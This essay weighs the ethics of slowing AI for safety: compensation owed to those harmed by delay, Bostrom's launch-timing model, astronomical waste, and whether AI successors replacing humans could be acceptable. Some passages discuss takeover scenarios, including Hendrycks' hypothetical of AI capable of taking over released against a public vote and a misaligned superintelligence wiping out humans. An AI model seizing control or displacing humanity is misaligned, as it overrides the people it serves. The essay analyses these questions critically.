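# Slowing AI for Safety: What Is Owed to the People Who Would Have Gained from Speed, and Who May Decide

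## Who gains and who loses when AI is slowed

A safety restriction on artificial intelligence is any rule, agreement or company decision that slows or limits the development or release of AI to reduce danger. In 2026, people who build the most advanced systems proposed several such restrictions. These are meant to lower catastrophe risk, the probability that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. They would also delay whatever good the restricted AI would have done, and some people will die or stay poor in the meantime. Whether those who impose the delay owe these people anything is a question of moral philosophy, and partly of law and politics.

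Suppose one person has a fatal nerve disease and her doctors expect her to live about three years, while another is twenty-five and healthy. AI developed at full speed would lead to a treatment for her disease in two years, but a restriction delays it to year four, and she dies before it arrives. The healthy man is unlikely to die of illness during the two-year delay, and if the restriction makes it less likely that a reckless project kills everyone, the sixty or so years he has left are a little safer. A catastrophe would kill her too, but without the treatment she has only about three years to lose, so she gains very little safety from the restriction and loses the cure.

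Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) applies the same division to whole populations. Other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have an interest in an early launch of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People who are comfortable and secure have an interest in a later one. The old and the sick may not live long enough to benefit from a later, safer launch. The poor have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. Bostrom finds that people in poor countries have fewer years ahead of them on average than people in rich ones, despite being younger, so their youth does not give them a greater interest in waiting. These claims concern only self-interest, and people may want something different for the sake of others, as when a grandmother prefers a later launch for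 her grandchild's benefit or the grandchild prefers an earlier one for hers.

### What the developers promise and what they warn of

Both sides of this conflict rest on forecasts, many of them from the same executives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also warned of cyberattacks, bioterrorism, serious economic disruption and loss of control of AI systems. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, and thought that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

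OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, has shifted his emphasis between AI's benefits and its risks. In September 2026 he said that the turn towards safety would have a cost and would be worth it (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). Three weeks later he pushed back against Anthropic's call for slower development, saying that the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacks because the benefits far outweigh them (Revell, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*, 2026). On 30 November he wrote that AI was already helping to find treatments for diseases, but also that people need limits on how much smarter than them a superintelligence may become (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026). These statements are less inconsistent than they seem, because a society can recover from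 scams and hacks but might not recover from losing control of AI.

Both men sell the product whose benefits they are forecasting. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to offer its shares to the public. But the medical forecast also has support from people who would like AI to go slower. Responding to earlier calls for a moratorium on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a writer who favours moving a lot more slowly still reasoned that anyone who thinks humans might cure cancer by 2200 should expect a good chance of a cure within years of AI becoming able to do the research humans do.

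### The compensation argument

Someone who speaks for the patient can use this conflict to argue that those who impose a delay must compensate the people who lose by it, in whole or in part. This is the compensation claim, and its steps are as follows.

1. A safety restriction postpones large benefits.
2. Identifiable groups of people lose by the postponement.
3. Imposing that loss on them is the kind of act that creates duties to them.
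4. Those duties include compensation.
5. A legitimate decision to restrict AI does not cancel those duties.

If all five hold, those who restrict AI owe compensation to the people who lose out because of the delay, even if the proper authority chose the restriction through the proper procedure.

Premises 1 and 2 are factual, but nobody can check them by observation alone, because they compare the world with the restriction to a world without it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on the subject in his own name, holds that even a perfectly run restriction "isn't costless", since it delays whatever unique benefits safe forms of the restricted AI would have brought. The benefits have to be unique because the restriction does not delay the patient's treatment if a narrower and safer system would have found it just as soon. Estimating the loss therefore requires estimating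 how soon the unrestricted AI would have produced a treatment and how soon something else would have. The estimate must also allow for clinical trials and distribution, and for the chance that unrestricted development ends in a catastrophe and nobody gets the treatment. The people at stake are some fraction of the 170,000 who die every day, by Bostrom's figure.

The word "identifiable" in premise 2 needs careful reading. Nobody will be able to name the individual who would have lived, but it may be possible to say that people over seventy, or people with a particular disease, lose more than others. That is enough identification for a claim on behalf of a group, though paying the group's members would require much more.

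Premises 3, 4 and 5 are moral. Better forecasts would change the estimate of the loss but wouldn't show what follows morally from imposing it. Premise 3 depends on whether restricting AI is more like injuring strangers or failing to help them. Most people judge these acts differently, even though the stranger may lose exactly as much either way. The dispute over whether a delayed cure counts as "harm" is about this premise. Premise 4 is a separate step because those who restrict AI might owe the losers no money, but instead an explanation, a hearing, or a delay no longer than the danger requires. Premise 5 concerns authority, and whether making the decision properly fulfills the duty to the losers or only permits a restriction that creates that duty.

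Premises 4 and 5 apply only if premise 3 holds. Someone who rejects only premise 5 could still make the claim against a company or an official who acted without authority, but would have to drop it against a parliament.

The argument also leaves open whether anyone should slow AI. A supporter of restriction could accept all five premises and still favor restriction, just as a state that takes a house to build a railway pays the owner and builds the railway. An opponent could think a restriction foolish but deny that it leaves anyone with a claim.

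### Terms

The cost of delay is the welfare people lose because a benefit of AI arrives later than it would have. If a drug reaches patients in 2032 instead of 2030, that is two years of illness and death the drug would have prevented. The term does not by itself imply that anyone wronged the patients. A forgone benefit is a good that someone would have received but did not, as distinct from a loss inflicted on them. A worker whose employer drops a planned raise has forgone a benefit, while one whose employer cuts existing wages has suffered a loss.

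How the gains and losses add up depends on whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, only people who exist now or will exist whatever is decided count, so extinction tomorrow would be bad because it would kill about eight billion people. On an impersonal view, possible future lives also count, including those that depend on the decision, so the same extinction would be worse because it would also prevent all future generations from existing.

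Prioritarianism is the view that a gain counts for more the worse off the person who receives it. On this view, an extra healthy year counts for more if it goes to someone who would otherwise die at forty than to someone who would otherwise die at ninety. Bostrom distinguishes this from the point that poor people get more use out of the same money. If a rich person had run out of cash and needed a taxi home, a hundred-dollar bill might do them as much good as it would do a poor person, but a prioritarian would still prefer that the poor person have it.

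It's less clear who is worse off when the good in question is life itself. If we count the years people have left, the old are worse off than the young, and giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch. The same priority favours a later one if we count the years people have already had, because the young are then worse off. Bostrom thinks this second measure is mistaken.

A decision has democratic legitimacy when it comes from a fair procedure in which the people subject to it, or affected by it, have a say. A speed limit passed by an elected council is legitimate even for drivers who oppose it. But the people subject to a decision can be very different from the people it affects. An American law slowing AI would bind AI companies in the United States, and it might also lengthen the wait for treatment of a patient in Nigeria, who has no vote there.

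### Five kinds of restriction

Restrictions on AI come in five main forms: company self-restraint, agreements between companies, executive orders, statutes and treaties. They differ in who decides and who has to comply, so they also differ in what a patient who loses out from the delay could complain about.

A company that restrains itself slows only its own work. Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", in which a company ahead of its rivals uses that lead to work on safety, from "dropping out of the race", in which it slows down even though it will fall behind. Landymore reports a small example of self-restraint from November 2026, when Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. The moral question in such cases is whether a company owes anyone a product that it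 has decided not to make yet. A patient who needs the product can still hope that a competitor will make it, but that possibility also makes the delay less effective as a safety measure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" by all the leading companies rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down.

When companies agree to hold back a product, patients can no longer get it from a competitor. They face a private group that controls much of the supply and that no voter chose. Such an agreement may also break antitrust law, which limits what rivals may arrange among themselves, so Amodei wants a waiver from the US government (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

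A politician's signature does not by itself change this. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," so it may not have slowed anything.

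Some people in the industry want government to play a larger role. In July, staff of rival companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI if that ever becomes necessary, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had written in June that democratic governments must set the rules, not companies acting alone, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

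A president or minister can use an executive order to restrict companies under powers granted by existing law. The order can take effect within days, and companies must comply. But no legislature has voted on this particular restriction, and perhaps nobody who will lose by it has had a hearing. The order's legitimacy then depends largely on how far an official's election, or an older law written for other purposes, can authorise the loss.

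Legislators debate and vote on a statute. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sketched one that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit outside evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, and pace frontier development more generally. He called stopping or pausing AI altogether infeasible and undesirable. Because legislatures can tax and spend, a statute could also create a fund for people who must wait longer for AI's benefits, which neither a company nor an official acting alone could easily match. The problem specific to statutes is that a majority who expect to outlive the delay may be imposing it on a minority who do not.

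Under a treaty, states bind one another. Carlsmith mentions the Chemical Weapons Convention and the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency as existing mechanisms, and thinks restraint within one country will have limited effect while other countries continue. The longest delays would probably need something like a treaty. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, and many patients will not live another fourteen years. A treaty would also affect people whose governments never signed it. If the United States and China agreed to slow down, the patient in Nigeria would wait as well, and before she could claim anything, someone would have to decide which of the two governments, if either, she should claim it from.

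## Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery: how large the cost of delay could be

In his working paper of February 2026, Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery, whereas people who want to stop its development sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation the disease will probably kill them within months, even though the risk on any one day is small. Whether to operate, and when, depends on how dangerous the operation is now, how quickly surgeons are getting better at it and how quickly the disease is progressing. Bostrom thinks everyone alive today is in a similar position, because ageing and disease will kill nearly all of them within decades and superintelligence might develop medicine that prevents this.

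Bostrom uses the comparison to calculate how long people should be willing to wait. He takes a person-affecting view throughout, so possible future people do not count in his figures.

### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the model allows only two choices: launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Bostrom assumes that without it people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

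(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

This threshold depends heavily on how much rejuvenation would extend life. If a successful launch raised people's remaining years only from 40 to 60, the threshold would fall to 33%.

The threshold also concerns only average life expectancy. Launching with a 96% chance that everyone dies at once still gives people 56 years on average, 16 more than they would otherwise have. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the risk can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A 50% chance that everybody dies then counts the same as the certainty that half of them do. Many people would see a large moral difference between the two.

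### How long to wait

A patient can postpone surgery while surgeons improve, and people can postpone superintelligence while researchers make it safer. Bostrom's timing model has four quantities:

- m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, set at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, set at 1/1,400, or 0.07%.
- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
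- r is the speed at which safety work reduces that chance. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, r = −ln(0.9) = 0.105.

After t years the risk has fallen to p₀·e^(−rt), and the number of years people can expect to live is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀·e^(−rt))/m₁.

The part before the plus sign is the life they can expect before the launch. The part after it is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years. E(t) is highest at

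t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

Another year of waiting lowers the risk by about r times its current level. During that year a fraction m₀ of the population dies, and most of them would have gained centuries of life if the launch had happened and gone well. Under the formula, people should therefore keep waiting as long as the fall in risk exceeds the share of the population that an immediate launch would have saved from dying that year.

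Suppose the risk today is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The best wait is 0.67 years, or about eight months, by which time the risk is 18.6%. If the risk today is 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years. The risk at launch is again 18.6%, because the starting risk affects only how long it takes to reach that level.

Bostrom finds that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an earlier launch. Very fast progress soon makes the risk small, so there is little reason to keep waiting. When progress is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. The longest waits come when progress is between these extremes and the starting risk is high.

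### Which death rate to use

Bostrom does not work out how many people would die during the eight-month wait, but his figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives about 42 million. An immediate launch would have had a 20% chance of killing those people anyway, so it would have saved about 34 million of them in expectation. In a world of 8.2 billion people, lowering the risk from 20% to 18.6% saves about 112 million lives in expectation.

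This trade-off is so favorable that it seems odd to stop waiting after eight months. The wait is that short because the model uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, which is far too high. That rate would mean about 205 million deaths a year, when the actual number is about 62 million, or 0.75% of the population. At the model's rate, about 137 million people die during the eight months, and an immediate launch would have saved about 110 million of them, so the gain and the loss nearly balance.

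Using 0.75% instead of 2.5% in Bostrom's formula lengthens the wait from eight months to about 11 years, with a launch at 6% risk. The table gives the best wait for several rates of safety progress. The 2.5% columns are Bostrom's results, and the 0.75% columns are calculated with his formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | 20% risk today, 2.5% die yearly | 20% risk today, 0.75% die yearly | 50% risk today, 2.5% die yearly | 50% risk today, 0.75% die yearly |
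|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 25.6 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 11.4 years | 9.4 years | 20.1 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |

Neither death rate is right as a constant. If 0.75% of people died every year regardless of age, the average person would have 133 years left, which is far too long. A constant 2.5% gives the correct 40 years, but it assumes people die at the same rate at every age, when in reality most die old. Economists call this assumption "perpetual youth", and *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), which also builds on it, describes it as elegant "even if not fully realistic".

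Forty years is a reasonable figure for choosing between launching now and never, because only the total matters there. But the best launch date depends on how many people die during the wait. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but even if yearly deaths reach 75 million by the mid-2030s, that will still be around 1% of them. In the example with a 20% risk, the best wait is therefore much closer to 11 years than to eight months. The choice of death rate matters much less when safety progress is fast.

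Another assumption in the model is that death rates fall on the day of the launch. Bostrom expects medical advances from AI systems just short of superintelligence to take time, since they must go through clinical trials and then reach patients all over the world. Treatments could be similarly slow to arrive after a launch. If they always arrived five years after it, a one-year delay would still cause about as many deaths, but among people who, without treatment, would die in the sixth year after the original launch date. Someone with three years to live would die before treatment arrived either way, so the people in greatest need of a cure are not always the ones who lose by waiting for it.

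At today's death rate, 62 million people die each year. A year's delay could lead to at most that many additional deaths, because an earlier launch would not prevent all of them.

How much people lose by waiting for superintelligence depends partly on what else their society does for the sick and old in the meantime. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, even without superintelligence, medicine will reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years, since most people could still expect to be alive at the end.

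### The break-even point

Carlsmith makes the same comparison by asking how much a year of delay must reduce the risk from AI to be worthwhile. He starts from the actual death rate of 0.75% and adds a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from another source, such as an engineered pandemic or nuclear war. He concludes that even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The required reduction is near the top of that range for someone who cares only about people alive today, and near the bottom for someone who cares only about humanity's survival. He thinks this reduction would be quite easy to achieve each year, "maybe not for decades, but at least for years".

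In the example with a 20% risk, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by two percentage points, which is well above his break-even. With a death rate of 2.5%, the break-even is about two points, so the same progress is only just enough. Much of the difference between Bostrom's eight months and Carlsmith's years of delay therefore comes from the death rate, even before future generations are counted. Carlsmith thinks ignoring those generations would be a glaring moral omission.

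The same test can also count against a pause. If the risk from AI is only 2% and a ten-year pause would halve it, the pause would lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point a year. At around 68 million deaths a year, about 680 million people would die during the pause, more than 8% of everyone now alive. If AI could have prevented those deaths, anyone who counts only existing people should reject the pause. They should reject even a two-year pause that halved the risk, because it would lower the risk by one percentage point while about 1.7% of the population died. Carlsmith criticises supporters of restraint who speak as if restraint were worthwhile at a risk of 1% or less, or who would lift a restriction only after something like a formal proof of safety.

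Binder (2021) had earlier weighed the risk of launching AGI against the background risks of waiting, in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found it worrying that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks.

All of these results depend on how quickly safety research lowers the risk, which nobody has measured, as Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Gan, an economist, fits a model to the judgments of the AI Futures Project. In that model, a lab that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the monthly danger from AI in 2.9 months. A risk that falls by a tenth each year takes 6.6 years to halve. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Gan models a danger that builds up month by month and Bostrom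 models the danger of a single launch. Still, a government that imposed a two-year delay today would have little idea whether it was gaining much safety or almost none in return for the lives lost.

### Discounting, caution and when to pause

Many people care less about the distant future than about the next few years, which economists represent with a discount rate. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years of life are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much. The highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to about 44%. In Bostrom's timing model, the wait of eight months becomes 2.6 years. With a starting risk of 50% and no safety progress, the best choice changes from launching immediately to never launching.

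If life after the launch is much better than life before it, discounting shortens the best wait instead, because impatient people want the good years sooner. If life is twice as good after the launch, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5%, 6.7 years at 3% and 5.7 years at 5%. But at a 3% discount rate, Bostrom's formula implies that people should wait whenever the risk is above about 34%, however good life after the launch would be.

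Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. To allow for this caution, Bostrom also counts each additional year of life for a little less than the one before. In the 20% example, with a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after launch, people without this caution should launch at once, while people with a medium degree of it should wait 1.1 years. He takes the degree of caution from research in health economics. It is mild, and on its own would lower the 97% threshold only to about 93%. Someone less willing to risk the life they already have would want to wait longer.

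The economist Charles Jones's 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, as Bostrom summarises it, models a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra income becomes less useful. People who are already comfortable gain little from becoming ten times richer, so they should not risk their lives for it. When the AI also reduces mortality, the planner should accept far more risk. In this kind of model, then, most of the case for taking the risk comes from medicine, at least for people who are not poor.

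Jones argued in 2016 that as societies become richer, it can be best for them to slow growth or direct research towards saving lives. In work from 2025, according to Gan, he considers how much to spend on reducing the risk from AI. This is a useful addition to a model in which people can only wait, because spending more on safety might reduce the risk as much with a shorter delay.

The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it to help them. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that. If such a system existed today and carried a 20%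 risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years, which is when the 25% rate ends. With a 5% risk, it would be 3.6 months. If people could also choose how quickly to develop the system, it would often be best to build it faster and then pause before wide release, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He chose these rates as plausible illustrations and did not measure them. If they are roughly right, restricting early research for a year would lead to about as many deaths as pausing for a year before release, but would improve safety less. Anyone who dies waiting would then have more reason to complain about the early restriction than about the pause.

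A pause also need not have a fixed length. In another version of the model, developers do not know how dangerous their system is and test it repeatedly as they make it safer. They launch early if it keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. The tests cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they still improve the expected outcome in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, by between 0.06% and 3.6%. Under such a policy, people waiting for a cure would not know when their wait would end.

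### Who loses most by waiting

Bostrom doesn't calculate the best launch date for particular individuals, but replacing m₀ in his formula with a person's own yearly risk of death gives a rough estimate. Suppose again that the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year. The woman with a fatal nerve disease and about three years to live should want a launch as soon as the risk is below about 76%. For an 80-year-old with a one-in-twenty chance of dying within the year, the figure is about 32%, so at a risk of 20% both should want to launch immediately. A healthy 25-year-old already has roughly the death rate that Bostrom expects everyone to have after a successful launch. He therefore gains almost no years of life from an early launch, and should wait until the risk is close to zero or until he is older.

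For people who are poor or miserable, the risk worth taking depends heavily on how much better their lives would become. Suppose rejuvenation failed and a successful launch added only 20 years of life. Someone whose life would become twice as good would gain from an immediate launch at any risk below 67%, and someone whose life would become ten times as good would gain at any risk below 93%.

This assumes that poor people would receive the benefits. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the country that leads in AI might benefit more than others, but he leaves the question out of the paper. If the new medicine reached a poor country twenty years after it reached a rich one, or never, many poor people would lose little or nothing from a delay, though a catastrophe would kill them like everyone else.

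If the worse off would benefit from an early launch, giving their interests extra weight makes the best delay shorter. Whether the old get that extra weight depends on how one measures who is worse off. Bostrom rejects counting the years someone has already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of a therapy that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just for having lived fewer years.

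Bostrom considers it more plausible to count a person's total lifespan, which makes the two claims equal. In rich countries, if life expectancy keeps rising as it has, the people with the shortest total lifespans are those now around 80, because younger people will benefit from decades of further medical progress and people of 100 have already lived longer than most. On this measure the extra weight goes mainly to older people, as it does if one counts the years people have left. He says the result is not obvious in poor countries, where many infants die.

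The best delay would be significantly longer if, as some people think, a human life is complete at about seventy, so that dying earlier is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. A successful launch would then be worth less, because the centuries of extra life it could bring would count for little. The young would be the worse-off group, since they have not yet had their seventy years and a catastrophe could take the remaining ones from them. The old have little to lose from a launch, but they would also have little to gain from living longer, so a prioritarian would give more weight to the young and wait.

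Bostrom replies that this view confuses age with the things that usually come with it, such as illness, loneliness and the loss of friends. He sees no reason why additional years would stop being valuable at seventy if medicine restored people to youthful health and their friends and family lived on too. He also cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life to spend the rest in excellent health, and the people who made decisions on their behalf systematically underestimated how much the patients wanted to live.

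The study is good evidence that life after seventy matters to the people living it, even when they are ill. It doesn't show whether they would value their three-hundredth year as much as their eightieth, and much of the value in the model comes from such late years. But a patient's complaint about delay does not depend on centuries of extra life. A woman of 75 who dies two years before a cure has lost something important even if the cure would have given her only another ten years.

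### Whether people want what the model maximises

Bostrom thinks that the concern of old and young relatives for each other roughly cancels out in the choice of a date. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom thinks that real preferences differ from the model much more than this. He expects that if ordinary people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, most would find the question bizarre and would reject even a 1% chance, let alone 20% or 95%. Many people, including Haggstrom, care about future generations. He considers it paternalistic to reply that they are confused and really want more years of life, and he is not willing to accept this paternalism when it comes with a 95% chance that everyone dies. He also criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

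Haggstrom cites no survey, so his claim about what most people would say is a guess. The model can also represent part of what he describes through discounting and caution. Someone who refused even a 1% risk in exchange for centuries of life would have a very high discount rate or be very cautious. But the model cannot represent a wish that humanity should continue after one's own death, or a refusal to let anyone risk other people's lives. If such wishes are common, it overstates how much people lose by waiting, at least by their own standards. The loss would be no smaller, though, for a patient who does want the extra years and would accept the risk to get them.

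Haggstrom also complains that the restriction to existing people works as "a kind of deniability clause", which lets Bostrom publish an argument for rushing ahead and then disown the conclusion as merely what follows from one moral view. Bostrom states the restriction openly in the paper's subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, but others can easily repeat the comparison with surgery or the 97% figure without mentioning it.

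Bostrom writes in the paper that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". In his models, one person could set the launch date, but in reality nobody controls it, and a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. When he posted the paper online, he advised readers not to fixate too much on the specific numbers and said that the best date, all things considered, would depend on important factors he had left out.

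## People not yet born: the 2003 calculation about delayed technology

Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out everyone who does not exist yet. These people account for almost all the lives at stake in his earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimates how many lives never happen because humanity is slow to develop the technology for settling space. Bostrom asked how a total utilitarian should respond to this loss. A total utilitarian wants the sum of well-being to be as large as possible, and so counts a happy life that never begins as a loss. People who favour slowing AI often rely on his answer.

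### How many lives a delay costs

The calculation covers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which has roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom borrows one estimate that a computer powered by a single star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and another that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. The supercluster could therefore run

10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

simulated human minds at once. If each of them lives for a century, every century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives. That is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

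For readers who doubt that simulated minds are possible, Bostrom also gives a figure for biological humans. Ten billion people around each star would make 10²³ people, so more than ten trillion future lives are lost with each second of delay. For comparison, about two people die each second today. He assumes that the future lives would be worth living, which he considers a weak assumption because most people think lives today are.

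On these figures, settling space one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity could. So a utilitarian seems to have an overwhelming reason to speed up technology.

### Why safety outweighs speed

Bostrom rejects that conclusion because extinction would cost far more than delay. A delay removes some years from the start of a very long future, while extinction removes all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation would last a billion years and be equally valuable in each of them, ten million years is only 1% of the total. Bostrom therefore concludes that lowering existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. (Existential risk here means the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential.)

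This comparison depends on how long the future is relative to the delay. The enormous populations don't affect it, because they multiply the losses from delay and from extinction equally. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving its present dangers, and would last only another thousand years if it did. Raising that chance to 81% would still justify a delay of up to about 12 years.

Bostrom coined his title phrase, "astronomical waste", for the loss from delay, but later writers have mostly used it for the loss from extinction, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term points out.

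The 10 million years measure how much delay a reduction in risk would be worth, not how long anyone could safely wait. Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of some other catastrophe, which would give humanity less than an even chance of lasting 700 years. Without that background danger, a year's delay would be worthwhile for humanity's survival if it lowered the risk from AI by about one in a billion, rather than Carlsmith's one in a thousand.

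The result also requires that later lives count about as much as earlier ones. Bostrom says his conclusion could hold under some discounting of the future, but it would fail under the ordinary kind that economists use. At a constant rate of 1% a year, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% would justify only about 15 months of delay. Utilitarians commonly reply that a person's happiness matters just as much if it comes later.

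A total utilitarian gives the woman with the fatal nerve disease the same weight as anyone else. But the eight billion people now alive are less than a ten-trillionth of the 10²³ who could live around the stars at one time, so nothing that happens to her could change whether a delay is worthwhile. Many people will see this as a fault in the theory.

Bostrom noted in 2003 that the answer changes on a person-affecting view, which by itself would make extinction about as serious a problem as world poverty, hunger and disease. He also thought it unreasonable to put the chance below 1% that technology would let some people then alive survive to enjoy the resources of space. They would have to live until that technology arrived, so someone who cares about them should want speed as well as safety. His 2026 model quantifies the conflict between the two.

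### Whether the future has to be human

The 2003 calculation counts future lives whether or not they are human. Matthew Barnett, who has argued against pausing AI, uses this against people who cite the calculation in favour of delay. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would also prevent the vast number of future lives that the calculation counts. But AI systems that killed or displaced humans might go on to settle the galaxies themselves, and their lives could be as valuable as human ones if they were conscious or had preferences that mattered morally. A utilitarian who ignores species would then judge the loss to be much smaller than the calculation suggests, and perhaps zero. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay depends on wanting the human species in particular to continue, which is not a utilitarian aim.

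He still thinks human extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but that their interests favour speed if the risk is fairly low. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he finds that only one of three moral perspectives clearly supports a significant delay for the sake of alignment (making an AI's goals fit what people want), and he does not find that perspective compelling.

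Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could consistently favour delay by arguing that the successors would feel nothing or would suffer, but he thinks supporters of delay rarely make that case. Some of his critics have tried to make it. A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* replied that the kind of beings that exist might matter much more than their number, and that other people who reflect carefully are more likely to reach values the commenter would share. In the forum discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, one participant argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue arbitrary goals, which need not include anyone's well-being. Another answered that it might look after its own well-being while wiping out humans.

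Nobody knows which of these is right, and Barnett thinks a utilitarian should therefore suspend judgment about delay. This does not follow from the 2003 arithmetic. If the future lasts a billion years, a ten-year delay to find out whether AI systems have good lives loses a hundred-millionth of it, while choosing the wrong successors could lose most of it. Barnett objects that delay could also be the mistake, since it might entrench human control and keep out successors who would have done better. That is possible, but people can still decide to create such successors after a delay, and they cannot reverse a decision to go ahead if an AI has killed them.

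Someone can also want humanity to continue without valuing the species for its own sake. Many living people want there to be later generations, and ending humanity would frustrate that wish however good the AI systems that came afterwards were. Barnett replies that people can't want this very strongly, because they save so little for distant descendants. Low savings are weak evidence, since one family's savings would do almost nothing for humanity's survival.

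In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), the AI safety researcher Hendrycks agrees with Barnett that impartial utilitarianism can favour replacing humans with happy AI systems, but he treats this as a reason not to let the theory guide AI development. He grants that perhaps none of the utilitarians he names at AI companies would endorse extinction, and that some might prefer a compromise in which AI systems get most of the universe and humans keep a small part. He doubts that anyone could control the outcome so precisely. He imagines a case in which the public votes to keep humans in charge, but utilitarians in a company release AI systems capable of taking over because they think human control would sacrifice too much future well-being. He calls letting such a view guide the technology "profoundly undemocratic".

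The view he fears has defenders. An essay from Forethought, a research group, argues for handing decisions over to AI systems that reflect carefully and revise their values, because locking in anything close to current human values would probably miss almost all possible value. But this argument also supports waiting until somebody can build AI of that kind.

Critics in the same forum discussion complained that Hendrycks assumes impartiality is wrong because he dislikes its implications. One wrote that impartiality would also have required slave owners to free their slaves, which they would have disliked too. Hendrycks instead proposes "Eigenism", the view that people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. This avoids replacing humans with AI systems, but it could also give an American legislator less reason to care about the patient in Nigeria who waits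 longer for treatment.

### A child who would not have existed

A total utilitarian may regret the lives that a delay prevents, but nobody can compensate people who never exist. People born after the delay begins can fall ill while waiting for a cure, so it is less obvious why they would have no claim.

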